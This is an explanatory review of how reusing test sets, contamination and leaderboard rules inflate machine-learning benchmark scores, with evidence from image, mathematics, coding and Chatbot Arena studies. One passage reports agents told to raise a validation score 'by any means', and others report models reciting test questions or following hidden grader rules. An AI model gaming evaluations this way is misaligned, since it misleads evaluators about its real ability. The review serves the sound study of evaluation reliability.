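These results apply to attackers who know nothing about the labels. Real competitors start with a good model, which rules out most of the wrong answers. Feldman and colleagues therefore attacked ImageNet using a model with about 75% accuracy. Their most effective strategy used only the model's two most likely categories for each image, which nearly turns the task into a two-class problem. With 5,000 submissions, the best attack inflated the score by about 3 points. On a two-class test set with random labels, the same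 number of submissions per test item inflates the score by 10 points.

This helps explain how ImageNet could remain reliable despite heavy use, but it gives little reassurance about tests with few possible answers. Many language benchmarks involve classifying a review as positive or negative, or choosing among four answers. For these, the theorem allows scores to be inflated nearly as much as in the two-class case.

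### Models that make similar errors

The introduction's example of 100 lucky bird classifiers assumed that their mistakes were independent. Mania and colleagues tested this assumption on 66 well-known ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Chance also affects the scores of similar models in similar ways. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but on a share $d$ of the $n$ test images one is right and the other wrong. Their scores will typically differ by about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For 50,000 images, that is 0.28 percentage points if $d$ is 38% and 0.17 points if it is 15%. Trying many similar models is therefore less likely to produce an unusually high score by chance than trying the same number of independent ones.

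Mania and colleagues calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet with 95% confidence that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary union bound gives 257,397 models, and taking the similarity between models into account raises this about fourfold. For both numbers, they assumed that people chose the models without looking at the scores.

They also proved a bound for adaptive choices, and in favourable cases similarity reduces inflation as much as adding noise does. But the bound requires similarity among all the models an analyst might have built in response to every possible sequence of scores, and nobody can check that by comparing the 66 models people built. A deliberate attacker could also choose dissimilar models, so similarity protects only against ordinary use.

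### AI agents and short descriptions

AI agents can test a model every few minutes, so they could quickly overfit to a test set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studied agents built on Claude Opus that trained models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling.

Some agents saw each model's exact score on a validation set. Others learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best, as in a version of the Ladder that hides scores. On data that neither group had used, the agents with less feedback did at least as well on all eight tasks. These agents could make up to 50 submissions with up to seven improvements, which allows about 14 million feedback histories at the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation items, the union bound keeps scores within 4.7 points of their true values, and a sharper inequality narrowed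 this to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that there is little overfitting in practice because successful methods are simple to describe. To test this, they had a language model summarise a successful agent's method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent given only this summary and the training data came within 5% of the original result in 38 of 41 cases. If methods can be described this briefly, there are relatively few of them, so the union bound has to cover fewer possibilities. The number of possible 32-token summaries is still large, though, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound gives a maximum error of about 20 points.

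The researchers then tried to make agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unused data. New agents working from short descriptions couldn't reproduce these gains, as the explanation predicts.

A weakness of these experiments is that Claude was presumably trained on many papers about ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the datasets in the study. A few words may be enough to describe a good method partly because years of work on the same images have made it standard. The 32-token count doesn't include that earlier reuse of the test data. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the model may have memorised some of the validation data, and recommend repeating the work on datasets newer than the model.

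### Leaderboards with several criteria

Blum and Hardt offered another explanation for the lack of overfitting. Researchers who respond only when a result clearly beats the record are in effect using the Ladder, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed that this protection can disappear when a leaderboard has several criteria.

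Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. Model A gets 10% of the first task and 90% of the second wrong, model B gets 40% of each wrong, and model C gets 90% of the first and 10% of the second wrong. If the leaderboard weights the tasks equally, B has the record and C doesn't beat it. But C is the best choice for anyone who cares only about the second task. With many possible weightings, many more submissions set a record under at least one of them, and each record gives developers more information about the test set.

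Allouah and Duchi proved that for a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows as $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a sufficiently large multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows as $\sqrt{k}$. For a million submissions, $\log k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000, although the required size also depends on the constants in the theorem.

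They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They used two models to create thousands of "routers", which choose at random which model answers each question, and then combined the promising routers by majority vote. One version of the attacker learned only about new records in the overall score. The other saw a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

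The researchers counted how often the final router ranked first on the test questions but not on a second set of questions that the attack hadn't used. This happened in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% of trials with only overall records. The router never ranked first on the second set. On one benchmark, requiring a margin of half a point reduced the rate from 56% to 8% for overall records, but only from 93% to 67% for task scores.

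These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most leaderboards would accept from one team. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to this, but their results show that experience with single-score leaderboards is a poor guide to modern language-model benchmarks, many of which publish a score for every task.

### What a worst-case bound can't say about ordinary research

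The $\sqrt{k/n}$ result limits how much inflation is possible but doesn't show how much has occurred. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and more than 15,000 papers have reported results on it, according to an article by Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Even with one test per paper, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the bound allows almost any amount of inflation. The real value of $k$ is unknown because researchers don't publish most of their tests.

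The attack also starts from labels that nobody can predict, so no gain in the test score reflects better prediction. Researchers usually have training data and working methods, and a score can rise because a new method is better. The theory doesn't show how much of an improvement is real.

The bounds also describe individual scores, whereas most people use benchmarks to compare models. If reuse inflated every score by 3 points, the ranking would still be right. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that some researchers tune their models on the test set because they think it is fair if their rivals do the same. Before that paper, no study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way. The comparison could still be unfair if one team tests far more versions than another.

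In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt asks why benchmarks have been so useful despite heavy reuse. In an article on the subject, Hardt notes that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, whereas statisticians wanted them locked in a vault. By the theory, Hardt writes, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Part of Hardt's answer is that rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do.

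Only new data can test whether reusing a test set has led to overfitting in practice. For example, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

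## Evidence from newly collected test sets

Researchers can check whether years of reuse have made a test set unreliable by building a second one with the same procedure and running published models on it. The models were developed before the new test set existed, so adaptive overfitting can't inflate their scores on it. The new scores are nearly always lower than the originals, but the cause is hard to determine.

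### What the drop and the order can reveal

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. Let $A_S$ be a model's score on the old test set and $A_D$ its true accuracy on images of that kind. Let $A_{S'}$ and $A_{D'}$ be the same quantities for the new test set. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

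The first part is mainly adaptive overfitting, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. We can't separate the first two parts for a single model because $A_D$ is unknown. Comparing many models helps separate them, since researchers built the later models after seeing more scores.

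Suppose that the best score in the bird competition rose from 70% to 90% over five years, and that the organisers then collected new photographs:

| Winner | Old score | New score if later gains were partly overfitting | New score if the new photographs are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Year 2 | 75% | 74% | 62.5% |
| Year 3 | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| Year 4 | 85% | 79% | 77.5% |
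| Year 5 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

With overfitting, successive gains of 5 points on the old test shrink to 4, 3, 2 and 1 points on the new one. On a graph of new scores against old ones, the line flattens, and the latest model's score drops the most. In the last column, every model makes 1.5 times as many errors on the new photographs as on the old ones. All the scores fall, but each gain of 5 points becomes a gain of 7.5, so the latest model's score drops the least.

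A flat line wouldn't prove overfitting, because wrong labels in the new test set would also flatten it. A line with a slope of 1 or more is good evidence that overfitting isn't growing from year to year.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. Its creators took them from a much larger collection. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues drew about 2,000 new test images from the rest of that collection. They matched the original mix of search keywords, such as "stealth bomber", the most common keyword for aeroplanes. One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates using the original instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They ran no models until the new set was final.

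All 30 models that they tested lost accuracy. These five are typical:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |

No model moved more than four places in the ranking. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.6 points on the new one, and the best model's lead over the ResNet grew from 3.6 points to 7.8. Cutout, a technique that hides part of each training image, added only 0.12 points to one model's score on the old test but about 1.5 points on the new one.

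In 2019, Recht and colleagues also built a new test set for ImageNet. They repeated the original searches on the photo-sharing site Flickr, kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the labels. On the resulting 10,000 images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On the competition's measure, which allows five guesses per image, the best model's drop equaled about five years of progress. The ranking of the models barely changed, however, and each point of accuracy gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. For a slightly different group of CIFAR-10 models, the corresponding gain was 1.69 points.

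The researchers suspected that their new images were harder, and they could show how easily that happens. Each worker saw a grid of candidate photographs and clicked those that showed, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who click a photograph is its selection frequency. By choosing photographs with different selection frequencies from the same pool, Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set:

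| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, but the average score varies by 14 points between them. That is about the difference between the best model and the weakest neural network that came after AlexNet.

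### Why matching the images went wrong

The matched version in the table had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original ImageNet images, which averaged 0.71 in the same experiment, so it should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder, because about ten workers per image are too few to measure selection frequency precisely.

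As a simplified example, suppose that 90% of workers would click a clear photograph and 50% would click an unclear one. In the original test set, which had already been through a quality check, 80% of the photographs are clear. In the raw pool from Flickr, only 20% are. If 8 of 10 workers clicked a photograph from the original test set, the chance that it is clear is 95%. For a photograph from Flickr with the same result, the chance is only 52%, because the pool has so many unclear photographs that a fair number of them receive eight clicks by chance. The two photographs have the same click rate, but the one from Flickr is probably harder.

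Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images were therefore almost 5 points lower, although they had earlier appeared to be 2 points higher. The bias also had the effect they had predicted when they repeated the matching with only five workers per image, as the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

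After correcting for this, they estimated that selection explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points that models lost on average. The other 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from overfitting or from further differences between the images. For example, the original images had met the standards of two generations of workers, while the new images had met only the second generation's standards.

The correction also lowered the slope for ImageNet to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that gains on the old test become larger gains on the new one, as originally found. The gains still seem to be about as large on the new test, which rules out the flattening in the bird example.

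### Is the drop itself a sign of overfitting?

A sceptic could accept the slopes and still attribute the 11-point drop on new photographs of the same objects to overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that their slopes can't rule out one form of overfitting. If test-set reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would move down without flattening.

If test-set reuse had caused the drops in accuracy, a method from 2012 must have benefited from it as much as one from 2018, which would be strange. The largest drops on CIFAR-10 were for random features, an older method that the researchers had programmed themselves. The size of the drop is also hard to explain by reuse, because a deliberate attack with 5,000 submissions inflated ImageNet scores by only about 3 points, and ordinary research overfits much less efficiently.

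The 2018 study contains a more direct test, although Recht and colleagues ran it to see whether it could predict the new scores. They moved the official CIFAR-10 test images into the training set and held out a fifth of the old training images for testing instead, repeating this for each fifth. If researchers had adapted their designs to the official test images, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out ones. For three models, it was the same or slightly higher:

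| Model | Official test images | Held-out training images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.0% | 93.5–94.0% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 96.0–96.5% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.2–97.4% |

Researchers had probably used some of those training images for validation, so the check isn't perfect. But it makes it unlikely that overfitting to the official test set raised scores by several points.

Handwritten digits provide another test with less distribution shift. MNIST, a standard collection from 1994, has 10,000 test digits. Its creators had prepared 60,000, released a sixth of them, and lost the rest. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the government archive that the digits came from. Error rates on them were slightly higher:

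| Model | Error on the 10,000 released digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Yadav and Bottou conclude that test sets become less reliable with repeated use, but far less than people had feared. After 25 years, reuse had inflated scores by at most about 0.4 points, and the best model still ranked first.

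Even this small difference may not be entirely due to overfitting. Chance would produce a gap like LeNet-5's only about one time in a hundred, but the models were all tested on the same 10,000 digits, so a slightly easy sample would raise all their scores. The sample also wasn't completely random, since half of the released digits are consecutive items from just 48 Census Bureau employees, whose writing was unusually neat.

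The models' ranking held up better than their scores. Yadav and Bottou explain that testing two models on the same examples measures the difference between them more precisely than it measures either model's error rate. Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Most of these errors are on the same digits, with 40 misclassified only by the first model and 10 only by the second. With a standard correction for multiple tests, one can make over 4,500 comparisons this clear and still be 95% confident in all of them. After only 50 tests, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate is half a percentage point, which is more than the difference between the models.

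### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come closest to an ideal experiment because the organisers usually split the test items at random into two sets, one for the public scores shown during the contest and one for the private scores that decide the final ranking. With a random split, distribution shift can't explain a difference between the two scores.

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private test scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that ranked entries by accuracy, the average difference was usually within 2 percentage points and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had an obvious flaw, such as a non-random split, a public test set of 90 items, or data from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

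They did find traces of overfitting. Gaps too large to be due to chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if teams were overfitting. In the largest competitions, the effect was at most about one point, even with up to 35,000 submissions.

An effect that small can still change who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes a Kaggle contest on detecting Higgs bosons with nearly 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a similar pattern in text search, where the top system on a public leaderboard would be expected to rank third or fourth on private queries. But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so chance could easily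 have changed the order of systems with similar scores.

Kaggle competitions last only months, and their organisers limit how often teams can submit, so the results can't show what ten years of unlimited testing would do. But CIFAR-10 and MNIST have been used that way, and the evidence from them supports the same conclusion.

### A fresh test of school mathematics

For language models, contamination is a bigger worry than adaptive overfitting because they train on much of the web. ImageNet competitors, by contrast, mostly trained on pictures that the organisers had separated from the test images.

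GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was long a standard test for language models. In 2024, the data company Scale AI paid people to write a private equivalent, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The researchers started with 2,108 problems, discarded any that a second person answered differently, and then selected 1,205 so that the sizes of their answers matched those in GSM8K (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

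"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" gives more evidence than most such studies that its new problems were as hard as the old ones, which came from GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. The new test was, if anything, slightly easier, so it would be difficult to blame a drop in a model's score on distribution shift.

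Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did about equally well on both test sets. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

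Memorisation explains some of the gap. A model that has seen a text in training tends to assign it a higher probability, and models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test problems generally had larger drops. But the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, had almost no drop.

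Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit without a leak, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark. They also point out that a small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the test, since a model that can solve a problem anyway gains nothing from having memorised the answer. Mistral's largest model, for example, was the only one in its family without a drop, but the company is unlikely to have kept the test problems out of that model alone.

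### Current models on altered questions

Writing 1,205 new problems is expensive, so later studies have mostly altered existing ones. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted reasoning errors. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, did 6 points worse on the altered problems, and GPT-4o did about 1 point worse. Two other small models did 2 points better, so a gap of one or two points probably means little.

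Another 2025 study, *DCR*, estimated how contaminated a model was and reduced its score accordingly. It lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 59.5% to 38.0%. These figures match multiplying the score by one minus the estimated contamination of 36.1%, which assumes that the model would have lost 36.1% of its correct answers without the leak. In the study that changed the numbers in the problems, Qwen 2.5 7B lost only about 1 point. The real effect of contamination may be larger than that, because a model that has memorised the steps of a solution can still use them with different numbers, but a loss of over 20 points seems much too large.

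GSM8K is now too easy to separate the leading models, and attention has moved to agents that write software. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

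Those drops are about twice as large as the worst on GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret. Altering a task to catch out a model that expects the original may also make it harder for a model that has never seen it. Both models lost a similar number of points and stayed in the same order, which would also happen if the altered tasks were simply harder. Researchers could check this by giving both versions to programmers, as Scale AI did with school problems, or to a model trained before the benchmark appeared.

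The study found more specific signs of leakage in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which hidden tests grade an agent's work. In one task, the agent harmonises a tune in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention the ranges, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four when asked what its instructions were. On 9 of 63 tasks, its normal attempts mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, mentioned such rules on one task.

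An automatic judge counted these cases, and some could be good guesses, since any harmony textbook gives the usual ranges of choral voices. The result of an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker is harder to explain as guessing. They edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the newer Kimi model kept following the hidden rule.

Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs that a commercial model was trained on test questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid part of each question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill it in. All three guessed correctly more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. This suggests that their training data included some of the older items, though some questions are also easier to complete than others. The researchers noticed patterns in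 their new questions that might help a model guess.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also measured contamination directly in four recent base models, language models that have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling of "example".

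A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
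| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, falls from first place to last. The word-for-word recitation of hundreds of questions is nearly conclusive evidence of contamination, because it would not happen by chance.

The adjusted scores are less informative than they look because they count recited problems as wrong. ERNIE recited 80.1% of GSM8K, so its adjusted score could not exceed 19.9%. Its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, which means it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions of which it recited 85.4%, the same calculation gives 97% for the rest.

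Either ERNIE can solve such problems without having memorised them, or it had memorised the others too but happened not to recite them. Only newly written problems could show which is true. The adjustment shows how much of a score comes from questions the model can recite. It doesn't show what the model would score on a clean test, so ERNIE isn't necessarily the weakest of the four.

The method can also miss leaks. None of the four models reproduced anything from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but a model can have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the whole question.

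Developers are better placed to check for contamination because they have the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, searched all the models' training data for benchmark questions by matching runs of eight tokens, and removed the documents that overlapped most. It found that contamination was rare. The search can't find paraphrased or translated questions, and the cleaning covered only the 18 benchmarks on which the paper reports results.

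### Training for the test without seeing it

A developer can also raise a benchmark score legitimately, by training the model on the kind of task that the benchmark contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It is like a student practising with past exam papers. The student hasn't seen the actual exam, but the difference between their score and that of someone who has never seen that type of question will partly reflect the practice.

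A newly collected test set can detect contamination, but it can't show whether a higher score comes from a better way to build models or from more training on similar problems. Suppose two developers train equally capable models, but only the first adds 50,000 school mathematics problems to the training data. The first model scores 80% on GSM8K and the second 65%. With no contamination, each model gets the same score on a fresh test such as GSM1k, because the extra training that produced the gap helps just as much on new problems of the same type.

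Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same relevant material before testing it. In the example, both developers' models would train on the same set of school problems and then score about the same. When the researchers did this for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, newer models no longer outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power.

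"Emergent" abilities seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the adjustment also removed most of these jumps once the models had been trained on the task. Small models had apparently been failing partly because they had too little training on that type of question.

Whether the unadjusted score is misleading depends on what someone wants to know. A teacher choosing a model to help with school mathematics should compare the unadjusted scores, 80% and 65%, because it doesn't matter to the teacher whether a model's skill came from extra practice. A researcher comparing two training methods needs the adjusted scores. Giving both models equal practice can also hide a real strength, if one had already learned the skill from ordinary text and the other had to be taught it.

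### What carries over from images to language models

Two findings from the image studies largely apply to language models too. First, small decisions about which questions to include can change every score by several points, so a drop on new questions is hard to interpret without checking whether they are harder than the old ones. Second, comparing two models on the same questions is more reliable than trusting either score alone, as long as neither model has an unfair advantage on those questions.

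Rankings are less likely to hold up on new test sets for language models than for image classifiers. The image classifiers kept their rankings partly because they shared the same training data, including its flaws. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of training images. Models got almost all of these right, but the overlap raised scores by at most 1 point and helped every model about equally. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so test questions in that data can raise one model's score without affecting the others. On GSM1k, some models lost 8 points and others none, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. Image models trained on pictures from the web presumably face the same risk.

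The reasoning from slopes also fails for language models. In the ImageNet study, later and better models had more opportunity to adapt to the test, so overfitting should have shrunk their gains on the new test set. Language models' exposure to a test doesn't rise steadily with their ability. A weak model may have memorised a benchmark that a strong one never saw, and the strongest models may have seen all of it and show no gap between the old and new tests, because they could answer the questions anyway.

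ImageNet's training images are public, so anyone can search them for copies of test images. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most language models, however, come with no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and only the developers have the data needed to calculate them.

A new test for language models also stays new for a much shorter time. Scale AI kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models it had to send the problems to the companies that run them. It held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked that way, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Any model trained on web text collected after publication may have the problems in its training data.

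## Evidence from audits of leaderboards and benchmarks

Testing models on a fresh set of questions can reveal that old scores are too high, but auditors can discover that a grader rejects correct answers or that a leaderboard's rules favour some competitors only by inspecting the benchmark itself. Audits of two of the most influential rankings of language models, Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified, found serious problems with both.

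### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Visitors keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed test set for a model to memorise.

The organisers convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

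$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

This allows two models to be ranked even if they were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with a common third model. The published rating is a logarithm of the model's strength, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead is expected to get about 64% of the votes when compared with the lower-rated model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. The lead researchers had a stake in the outcome because they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear too rarely. However, most of the votes they used came from public data.

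"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once under anonymous labels. The companies saw the scores privately and could withdraw any version. In about 5,800 battles (head-to-head comparisons of two models) collected from the site between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

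The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the Arena's public leaderboard was not the one it released. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. They added the released version to the Arena and changed their rules.

### The best of ten equally good models

Private testing inflates ratings even if nobody customises anything. Suppose a company submits ten versions that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1,200, and that each measured rating typically misses by 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest, its expected rating is

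$$1200 + 10 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_{10})\right] \approx 1200 + 10 \times 1.54 \approx 1215,$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The published rating is about 15 points too high for the same reason that the luckiest of the hundred bird classifiers was overrated.

A rating error of 10 points is realistic. When a model plays evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, the typical error in its rating is about $347/\sqrt{v}$ points after $v$ votes. This is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena now requires, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

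| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess with an error of 10 points | Expected excess with an error of 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the highest-rated one also tends to select a better model. Suppose the true ratings of the ten versions typically vary by 20 points and the error is still 10. The winner's measured rating would be about 34 points above the average version's true rating, with about 27 of those points due to higher quality and 7 due to luck.

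The distinction matters because the researchers and the operators disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the results inconsistently. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. The operators, then called LMArena, correctly object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require scores that typically vary by 65 points, and most of that variation would have to be real differences in quality.

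LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because it is close to the 14 points in the table. Even 11 points can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction. But if identical models can end up 17 points apart by chance, a company that may submit two copies and publish the better rating has an advantage over one that submits a single copy.

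Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097. The 38-point gap is about twice its typical error, so the second version was probably better, at least by Arena voters' standards. Learning this has some value for a company, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, Willison points out that LMArena's initial response did not address the main issue, that companies could test dozens of models and leave the lower scores unpublished.

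### Unequal access to the questions

Testing on the Arena also gives companies data, because they can record the questions sent to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

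LMArena objected that the paper had left out models such as Llama, and it put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two figures differ by only 2.3 percentage points.

Access to these questions is useful because visitors often repeat them. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data in the mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on the general-knowledge test MMLU:

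| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell slightly. The researchers treat this as a sign of possible overfitting to the Arena, but it could equally be legitimate training on the test task. MMLU is also a poor check for overfitting here, because its multiple-choice questions don't measure the quality of a conversation.

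LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't apply to the Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that figure comes from models that were not trained for this experiment. The experiment's training may have fitted its models to GPT-4o's judgments more than to people's. The experiment supports the claim that Arena data helps on Arena-style questions, but it gives little idea of how many rating points the data adds.

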